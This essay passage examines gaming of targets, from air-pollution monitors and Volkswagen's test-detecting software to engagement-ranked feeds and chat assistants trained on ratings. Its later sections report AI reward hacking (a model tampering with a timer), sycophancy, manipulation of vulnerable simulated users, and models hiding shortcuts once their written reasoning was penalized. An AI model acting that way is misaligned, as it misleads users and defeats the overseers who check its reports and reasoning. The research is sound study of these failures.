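NBER's *Earnings Consequences of the Clean Air Act* (2014) calculates that the one percent gain in earnings was worth about $260 a year. If the effect lasts through a career, it is worth $4,300 per person in present value, or $6.5 billion for the roughly 1.5 million children born each year in the affected counties. Nobody could notice this gain in their own life, and the monitors did not record it. So a target's hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Another study that Aldy and colleagues review estimates that the fine-particle limit prevented 180,000 dementia diagnoses between 2004 and 2013, a benefit the EPA had not listed when it set the limit in 1997.

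### Costs, and effort near the monitors

Cleaning the air reduced some workers' earnings. Aldy and colleagues describe a study of plants that came under stricter rules after 1990. Over nine years, the average worker at these plants lost the equivalent of 20 percent of a year's earnings, and those who had to change employers lost 120 percent. The losses totaled $5.4 billion, which is less than the estimated gain for a single year's births in the early 1970s, though the two figures come from different decades and neither includes what firms spent on equipment. Aldy and colleagues think researchers can't yet calculate the benefits and costs of the whole act.

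Regulators also concentrated on the places where they were measured. In one of the studies in that review, factories within a kilometre of a monitor that was over the limit cut their emissions into the air by 38 percent. Part of this was effort diversion, as more pollution went into water, which offset 9 percent of the reduction, and emissions rose by 11 percent at plants that the same firms owned in counties under the limit. Because the shift to other counties makes the comparison group dirtier, comparing counties makes the law look more effective than it was. On the other hand, the comparison misses the benefits of national rules, such as exhaust standards for new cars, that cleaned the air everywhere.

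A rule about petrol failed more completely. It required refiners to remove some of the compounds that form ozone, a gas that irritates the lungs, but let them choose which. They complied by removing butane, which was the cheapest to take out but contributes less to ozone than the others, and ozone did not fall. California specified the contents of petrol more closely, and its ozone levels fell, mostly in cities.

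### Dirtier air on unwatched days

Running a particulate monitor every day costs about twice as much as running it every sixth day, so the EPA long let many sites use the cheaper schedule. It published the monitoring dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

The satellite measures how much sunlight the particles in a column of air scatter and absorb. It passes over every morning, whether or not the monitor below is running. Zou matched its readings from 2001 to 2013 to the ten-kilometre squares of land that contained a monitor. Where monitors ran one day in six, the air contained on average 1.6 percent less particulate pollution on that day than on the other five. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so they should not produce such a gap. The gap did not appear at sites that measured every day, and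 it disappeared when a monitor was retired.

The gap was larger than average, at more than 7 percent, when a county's recent readings were close to the limit, and there was almost no gap when its air had been good. Local governments probably contributed to the gap. They issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and pollute less on days with bad air, and in 346 cities and metropolitan areas such warnings were 10 percent more likely on days when the monitor was running.

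Zou's evidence suggests that polluters cut back on monitored days and did not pollute more on other days to compensate. The monitoring schedule therefore did not make the air dirtier, but it could let a county escape stricter rules. If the gap were 7 percent all year, a county that recorded 14.5 micrograms of fine particles would have had a true average of about 15.4, above the limit of 15 that applied at the time.

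The distortion is much smaller at the typical site. A gap of 1.6 percent makes the recorded average about 1.3 percent too low, compared with the 10 percent fall in particulates that Chay and Greenstone attribute to the law's first year. Infant deaths and adult earnings are also independent checks, because nobody can improve them by choosing when to run a furnace. The evidence of gaming therefore does not overturn the large early gains. It is unknown how many later gains people lost because counties wrongly passed.

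The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, has since tried to estimate how many counties might be passing wrongly. Its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9 percent higher on days when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. Among the sites it analyzed that had dirtier air on unmonitored days, 18 percent would have switched from passing to failing if the readings had included the difference. Pollution was also about 4 percent higher when monitors that should run daily were off. Staff switching monitors off when they expect bad air could explain that gap, but the published calendar can't. The inspectors had no proof of deliberate evasion at any particular site.

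The EPA agreed to stop publicizing the schedule and to check monitors against other pollution measurements. It had done the first by September 2025, about half a century after the six-day schedule began and four years after Zou's paper.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Car makers had a similar opportunity because the official emissions test follows a published routine. The car stands in a laboratory with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2008 Volkswagen began selling diesel cars in the United States that passed this test easily, and marketed them as "clean diesel".

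The cars' software could recognize the test by tracking the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the notice of violation the EPA sent the company in September 2015. A car that speeds up and slows down in the official pattern while nobody turns the wheel is almost certainly being tested on rollers. When the software detected a test, it ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles, rose to between 10 and 40 times the legal limit.

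Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had hired them to measure emissions from diesel cars in everyday American driving. They put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally met it. After they published the results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the cheating only when regulators refused to approve its models for the next year.

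By then the cars had been on the road for about seven years. Alexander and Schwandt (2022), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, used vehicle registrations to compare how children's health changed as the cars spread to different parts of the country. Some cars emitted up to 150 times as much as a comparable petrol car. If one car in a thousand emits 100 times the normal amount, total exhaust rises by about 10 percent. Alexander and Schwandt estimate that an increase of that size raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9 percent and acute asthma attacks among children by 8 percent.

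Places where the cars sold well may have been changing in other ways. But Volkswagen marketed the cars to environmentally conscious buyers, who did not know they were dirty, so sales are unlikely to have been higher because the air was getting worse. The birth weight result differs from Chay and Greenstone's finding that particulates affected infant deaths but hardly affected birth weight. The two studies concern different mixtures of pollutants at very different concentrations, so both results could be right.

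Congress's limits on exhaust had still made ordinary new cars far cleaner than those of 1970. In this case, though, the laboratory test was almost useless as a measure of pollution on the road, because a car could score perfectly however much it polluted there.

### When a false fuel rating helps the buyer

European regulators set carbon dioxide standards for cars, again using laboratory tests. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) document a sharp increase in gaming of these ratings and examine its effect on car buyers. A false rating misleads buyers about how much fuel they will use. But gaming also saves manufacturers the cost of real improvements, and competition can lead them to pass some of that saving on through lower prices.

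Suppose that meeting a standard honestly adds €1,000 to a car's price and saves its owner €600 in fuel, while gaming the test adds €100 and saves no fuel. Compared with having no standard, the buyer loses €400 if the carmaker meets it honestly and €100 if the carmaker games the test. The false rating might also lead someone to choose the wrong car, which could cost a further €50, but that buyer would still be €250 better off than if the carmaker had met the standard honestly.

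The figures are invented, but in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, lower prices help buyers more than their mistakes hurt them over a wide range of assumptions, so buyers gain on average even when the false rating fools them. This result depends on a strict standard. Without one, a firm that exaggerates its cars' efficiency has no compliance costs to save, so buyers get the misleading information without a discount.

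In this model, buyers' gains may come at everyone else's expense, because the standard exists to limit emissions that harm other people. Buyers also have little reason to expose this kind of gaming. Honest manufacturers might expose it, but they face strong pressure to game the standard too. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that a standard roughly triples the profit a firm can make by gaming when all its rivals are honest.

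### Automated monitors in China

China's pollution figures were unreliable because the people who reported them were judged on them, as with its false harvest reports in 1958. Around 2008 to 2012, cities counted their own "Blue Sky Days", when pollution stayed below a set level. Researchers found suspiciously many days just under the cutoff, according to a discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of the system's later history. From 2013 the government built about 1,500 automated stations in 367 cities to measure pollution continuously.

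*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after 654 dates on which different places switched to the new machines. Real pollution varies with the weather, but it would not be expected to jump on the day a machine is installed. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles less than ten micrometres across, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

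Greenstone and colleagues found that the jump in readings was larger in poorer cities and in cities where the air was actually dirtier. This pattern suggests manipulation, because dirtier cities had more reason to underreport pollution, but some of the jump could have occurred because the new machines gave higher readings than the old ones.

Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch. Such searches predict purchases well, so people had probably been protecting themselves too little because they believed the official figures. This hidden harm came from the false figures themselves, in addition to any harm from weaker regulation.

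The repair may not have lasted everywhere. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines a later reform that assigned outside monitors to the stations. It links the reform to business deals with those monitors, followed by declines in reported pollution and in enforcement against nearby polluting firms. Real improvements in air quality could also explain both declines. If the study's interpretation is correct, the monitors did not stay independent, because the local interests they were meant to check could reward them with business and no longer needed to alter the data themselves.

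### Lives without a dollar value

For years the US EPA put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that a proposed rule would prevent and compared it with the cost of compliance. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that the change appeared in a rule that weakened pollution limits for power-plant turbines.

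The EPA argued that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions are much lower, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). It promised to resume the estimates once it has better models. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits. But the turbine rule contained no analysis of health benefits, as Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments* reports.

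The EPA is right that these estimates are uncertain, because they depend on how many deaths a small change in pollution causes and on the dollar value of a life. But leaving out a benefit has the same effect as valuing it at zero, while the costs still count in full. A rule that costs industry $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of harm has a net benefit of $2 billion. If the EPA leaves out the harm prevented, the rule looks like a $1 billion loss and repealing it looks like a saving. A range of estimates would express the uncertainty without this bias. Alexander and Schwandt also found that car exhaust harmed children at all levels of pollution, which is evidence that reducing exhaust has benefits even where the air is already fairly clean.

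The omission is large. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing risks to life, told Newsday that the air rules in question account for most of the deaths prevented by the EPA's recent regulations. Irfan reports that the EPA had estimated that the fine-particle limit it set in 2024 would bring up to $46 billion in health benefits by 2032, far more than it would cost.

That limit is partly protected, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets the maximum concentrations that counties must meet. Rules for particular sources, such as turbines and cars, have no such general protection. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will eliminate about $780 billion in benefits from cleaner air, in addition to the climate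 benefits lost. This model forecast has the kind of uncertainty the EPA objects to. The EPA's new method would assign no dollar value to any part of that loss that comes from fine particles or ozone.

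## Online feeds and chat assistants tuned to user reactions

In all the earlier cases, people found the ways to raise the number. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, had to think of a way to beat the emissions test before they could program it into a car. In a social media feed, software does most of the searching. A program predicts from a user's past behaviour that they will reply to an angry post and puts it near the top of their screen, without any employee deciding to show it to them.

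### How a feed is ranked

The proxy is *engagement*, meaning what users visibly do with a post. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, explain, Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, such as replying, sharing, or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. The program then combines the predictions into one score for each post:

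score = sum over reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

In the code Twitter published that spring, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. The probabilities below are invented, and the example ignores the other eight reactions.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.24 |
| An insult aimed at the other party | 5% | 5% | 0.70 |

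The insult ranks first even if the user replies only out of irritation and would rather not have seen it. Economists distinguish *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from what people do, from *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want. Twitter's formula did subtract points from posts that a user was likely to ask to see less of. But people seldom make such requests, so platforms have far more data on clicks than on considered opinions.

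### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Milli and colleagues tested how far the two kinds of preference diverge. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking program would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

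| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

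Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site, so the proxy rose. But users' satisfaction with the tweets hardly changed overall, and it fell for political tweets.

Ranking by stated preferences also had a drawback. When the researchers reordered each person's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers could avoid this by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, but they had only about twenty tweets per person to work with.

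The study may understate the ranking's effect, because if writers have learned that anger brings attention, the chronological feed used for comparison is angrier too. The study also measures reactions to single tweets, which may not last.

### Do click-seeking algorithms make users more extreme?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks gets more clicks by changing its users than by learning their tastes, because it is easier to find things that a more predictable user will click on. In his account, people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm learns to push users towards extremes.

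This requires the algorithm to benefit from a change weeks after making it. A program trained by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts behaviour to raise a total reward over time, could do so, unlike one that only predicts the reaction to the next post. In 2019, Google researchers described using reinforcement learning on YouTube. A company that tests many versions of its feed and keeps the one that brings the most people back may also select for such effects without knowing it. The mechanism is possible, but the evidence that algorithms learn it comes from simulated users.

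Researchers can more easily test whether feeds make real people more extreme, by any mechanism. Research that Milli and colleagues review found that viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for such material. Earlier critics had thought YouTube led viewers to these channels step by step.

The largest experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Some consenting users got a chronological feed instead of the usual one. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their political attitudes and feelings about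 the other party had not measurably changed. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources didn't change attitudes either.

This result is not conclusive, for two reasons. First, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) note that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its standard feed showed less misinformation than usual. Second, switching off an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that switched users between chronological and algorithmic feeds, in both directions. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues over seven weeks, but users who moved to the chronological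 feed did not shift back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither switch significantly changed users' dislike of the opposing party.

The content of the feed can affect that dislike. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in which researchers reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down made users feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

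Feeds can therefore shift opinions and hostility a little, at least on X. Nobody has shown that they turn ordinary users into extremists, or that any effect arises because extreme users are easier to predict. The evidence supports Russell's claim better as a description of what a powerful enough optimizer might learn than as an account of what these platforms have done.

### Would users be better off without the platforms?

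For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to leave for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group to do it. Those who left spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarized views and reported being happier.

People had demanded an average of $180 to leave Facebook for a month, according to the American Economic Association. After a month away, they valued it $14 to $18 less, so most of the value remained, though many continued to use it less. Some of their earlier use may have been habit, in which case the price people put on a service overstates what it does for them.

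The gain in happiness was also small. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) reports a larger experiment from 2020, which compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook gain would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. These experiments removed the whole platform, including friends' messages, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking.

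They also removed one person at a time, leaving that person's friends online. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students what they would want if everyone left together, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In a 2023 version of the paper, students needed about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. Yet on average they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. The figures differ between versions. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that students without accounts would pay $67 to have others deactivate their TikTok accounts and $39 for Instagram.

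A student who joins a platform to avoid missing out adds to the pressure on everyone else to join. Each person's choice is sensible, and the number of users rises, but according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, 60 percent of TikTok's users and 46 percent of Instagram's came out worse off. This casts serious doubt on treating popularity as proof of value. But college students may be unusually sensitive to what their friends do, so the result may not hold for older users.

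### The 2026 court cases

Juries have considered whether designing for engagement harms children. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube since she was 6 and later became absorbed in Instagram. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that this was the first jury to treat social media apps as defective products. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for misleading people about the safety of its platforms.

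The Los Angeles jurors judged features such as endless scrolling, automatic playback and notifications. They had to ignore what the woman had seen online, because federal law protects platforms from liability for users' posts. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that ten of the twelve sided with her, and that she had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness. The companies blamed her home life and noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The verdict concerns one person, so it can't show how the apps affect a typical child. Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

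PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that in August the judge said Meta's platforms were like factories and the psychological harm to children was like their pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month. But he refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

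Later that month Meta agreed to pay most American states up to $17 billion over ten years. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day, hidden like counts, and no notifications during school hours. An independent auditor will check compliance. The settlement makes a feed without personalized ranking only optional for these users, so it limits how long they spend on feeds ranked for engagement more than it changes the ranking.

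Under Meta's settlement, the daily limit will drop to one hour only if other platforms accept similar terms. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that about 30 percent of the money also depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying as much. A platform that restrains itself alone may lose its young users to another. Newspapers had reported in 2021, five years before the settlement, that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenage girls.

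A second Los Angeles trial could have produced more evidence, but Meta settled with the plaintiff in October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap settled soon after, during jury selection.

### How chat assistants learn from ratings

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT also learn from people's reactions. A company first trains a model to predict text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't make it helpful. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same question. From their choices, a second program called a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score, so that

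chance a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters should choose A 73 percent of the time. The company then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for raters' opinions, which are a proxy for the answer's quality.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Training on such choices can produce *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

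### The over-flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and supporting a decision to stop taking medication.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

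The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it released the update because the figures were good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reported in *The New York Times* that people using the new version were more likely to return each day, and that an internal team had found it too eager to validate them.

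OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, two days after the release, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Wells Fargo, by contrast, took 12 years after an internal warning to drop its sales goals. OpenAI could act quickly because the flattery was crude enough that people mocked it publicly, and because it had kept an earlier version that it could give to all users at once.

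Milder flattery might never have caused an outcry, and users do not always welcome a correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model that August, many people protested that they missed GPT-4o, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

### Flattery and users' judgement

For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models descriptions of things people had done and compared the replies with human ones. The models endorsed the person's behaviour about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when the description mentioned deception or manipulation.

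The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute where other readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read either a flattering or a more critical response. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattery made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted them more, and were more willing to use that AI again.

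The experiments measured people's intentions just after reading, not their later behaviour. In the real conflicts, some participants may have been right, so their greater confidence may not always have been a mistake. But the ratings are still worrying. If people prefer answers that worsen their judgement, a company that trains on their ratings will increase the harm even as the ratings rise.

### When training pushes a reward too far

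The standard early measurements of what happens as optimization pressure on a reward model increases come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Comparing rewards with real human opinion at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "true" judge and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then produced many answers to each question and picked the one that the small model scored highest. The imitation's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell, following roughly

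true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models and more training data delay the fall. For picking the best of n answers, d² is close to ln n − 1 when n is large. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results are:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
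|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

A moderate search improves the answers, but an extreme one erases the whole gain. Developers usually guard against this by penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The score can then rise without limit while the answers are no better than at the start. The reward models they examined did not seem to make such errors.

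Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the assistants learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An average over all users would hardly show the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

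Developers now also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing software that passes its tests. This removes the incentive to flatter but leaves other ways to cheat. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case, the model was supposed to make a program faster and instead tampered with the timer.

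Training against a test of misbehaviour can fail in a similar way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) experimented on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which a model might behave badly. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, the same pattern as the score inflation Koretz found in schools. The developers noticed this because they had kept a check they didn't train on. Training a model on a quite different task, advising people on ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

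Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is solving a problem or taking a shortcut. Google lost part of this check when it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning during a training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. OpenAI researchers had deliberately produced a similar effect in 2025.

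Penalizing the description of a behaviour can remove the description without changing the behaviour. The written reasoning was useful because the model's reward did not depend on it. Once the reward depended on it, the reasoning became another proxy to satisfy, and fewer shortcuts in the reasoning no longer meant that the model was taking fewer. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

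## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the eight cases, two look like net gains, one was a disaster, two had mixed results, and researchers still dispute the other three.

| Case | Proxy | Stakes | Effect on the underlying goal | Main loss | How people found it | Time to correction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain quotas in China | Reported harvests | Officials' careers and freedom | Villages lost the food they needed | At least 16.5 million lives | Peng Dehuai's warning, then mass death | About a year to respond, longer to end the famine | Harm |
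| English hospital waits | Patients over a maximum wait | Chief executives' jobs | Shorter waits, probably fewer emergency deaths | Missed follow-up care, neglect at Stafford | Incident reports, patients' relatives | About four years at Stafford | Gain |
| Quality of medical care | Readmissions, surgical deaths, routine checks | Payments, reputations | Unclear | Possibly lives, and surgery for the sickest | Researchers using Medicare records | Six years for one flaw in the readmission penalty | Disputed |
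| School tests | Pass rates | Closure, dismissal | Better math in grade 4, little change in reading | Some weak pupils' education and earnings | Tests without stakes, tax records | 10 to 13 years | Mixed |
| Police figures | Recorded serious crime | Commanders' posts | Crime fell, but CompStat's part is doubtful | Ignored victims, needless arrests | Officers, audits, household surveys | Six years in England, unfinished in Washington | Disputed |
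| Company targets | Output, sales, pace of work | Pay, dismissal | More output at Safelite, no more trust at Wells Fargo | Fake accounts, probably injuries | Customers, reporters, staff studies | 12 years at Wells Fargo | Mixed |
| Air pollution | Monitor readings, laboratory tests | Compulsory controls, permission to sell cars | Fewer infant deaths, higher adult earnings | Extra pollution from cars that cheated | Road tests, satellites | 7 years for Volkswagen, about 50 for the monitoring calendar | Gain |
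| Feeds and chat assistants | Engagement, ratings | Revenue, the training reward | Little change in satisfaction with feeds | Hostility, flattery | Experiments, users' complaints | Four days for GPT-4o, years for feeds | Disputed |

Some rows combine opposite results. For example, piece rates helped Safelite, but sales quotas harmed Wells Fargo's customers. Any explanation therefore has to account for differences within rows as well as between them.

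### What separates the gains from the harms

How close a measure is to the goal only partly explains whether a target helped or harmed people. Patients disliked long waits, so the English targets measured something close to the goal, while a count of bank products was a poor guide to customers' trust. But tons of grain measure food almost directly, and the grain quotas did the most harm. Dust in the air is only indirectly linked to infant survival, yet limiting it saved lives. Who produces the figure seems to matter more. Village leaders wrote their own harvest reports, whereas a factory could influence a pollution monitor only by changing what it emitted, or when.

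How a proxy is connected to the goal also matters. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so bases part of the grade on how many questions each pupil asks. Pupils will ask more questions, including many that get in the way of learning. Wells Fargo made the same mistake. Its loyal customers tended to have several accounts, so it paid staff to open more.

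Neth's argument that targets do most harm where things were already well balanced fits more of the record. Waiting times in England were very long and American air was very dirty, and both improved. Texas schools at risk of the lowest rating helped their weak pupils, while schools close to a high rating harmed theirs. CompStat fits poorly, because American cities had plenty of serious crime to reduce but Eckhouse found no sign that the system reduced it. China fits worst, because its villagers were already poor when the quotas caused them to starve.

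Stakes affect how hard people respond, but not whether the response is good. Wales set waiting-time targets without penalties, and waiting times improved much less than in England. But both the best and the worst cases had severe penalties. Stakes were weak in New York, which only published surgeons' death rates, yet surgeons apparently began avoiding the sickest patients. People under pressure seem to choose whatever response is easiest, which in Texas depended on how many failing pupils a school had.

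Independent checks look like the best predictor of success, but this is partly circular, because nobody can establish without one that a target worked. A check also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. England and Wales had a household crime survey throughout the years when police failed to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. The Stafford hospital's high death rate was public in 2007, but its managers explained it away.

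People can also misread a clear figure. Business of Government (2016), a public management website, describes an experiment in which Martin Baekgaard and Søren Serritzlew of Aarhus University gave 1,784 Danes figures on complications after hip operations at two hospitals. When the hospitals were labelled "public" and "private", people thought the public hospital had more complications even when the figures showed the reverse. They read the same figures correctly when the hospitals were labelled "A" and "B".

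Some checks failed for reasons that would have been easy to fix. Random monitoring days, for example, would have stopped American polluters from planning around the published calendar. Manheim suggests keeping a metric secret, choosing it at random or choosing it only afterwards, though he notes that this can seem unfair to the people being judged.

In many of the worst episodes, people who reported problems were in danger. Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai, and New York police took Adrian Schoolcraft to a psychiatric ward. Such treatment helps explain why the harms lasted, but not why they began. Volkswagen doesn't fit this explanation, because outsiders found the fraud. At Amazon, internal teams reported that fast work was linked to injuries, but managers rejected their advice.

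Most of the institutions that delayed were free to stop sooner. Wells Fargo could have dropped its sales goals at any time in the 12 years after its investigator's warning, and the EPA could have stopped publicizing its monitoring schedule decades earlier. Social media is the main exception, because if only one platform limits children's use, it may lose them to a rival.

Six features that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, so eight cases can't isolate the effect of any one. In China, nearly all the problems occurred together. The people being judged reported the figures themselves and feared punishment, and the leadership had neither outside data nor subordinates who dared to contradict it. But English hospitals also recorded their own waiting times under threat of dismissal, and patients still benefited, perhaps as much from growing budgets as from the target itself.

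### Do eight cases mislead?

Well-known cases overrepresent failures, because a scandal attracts far more reporters, inquiries and researchers than a clinic that meets a vaccination target. Suppose that, out of 100 targets, 60 do modest good and 10 do serious harm. If researchers study one in 20 of the successes and half of the failures, they will publish three studies of gains and five of harms.

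The record is also biased in the other direction, because losses that nobody measured don't appear in studies. Researchers could show that American schools taught more math, but national tests of music and art were too infrequent to show clearly what children missed in those subjects. Even large effects can stay hidden for a long time. Congress passed the clean-air law in 1970, but economists didn't publish the evidence that it had saved infants until 33 years later, and the evidence on earnings came 11 years after that. Both findings were possible only because governments had kept birth, death and earnings records for other purposes. If a target had eroded trust or curiosity in 1970, researchers would have no such records to study.

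### What reviews of many studies find

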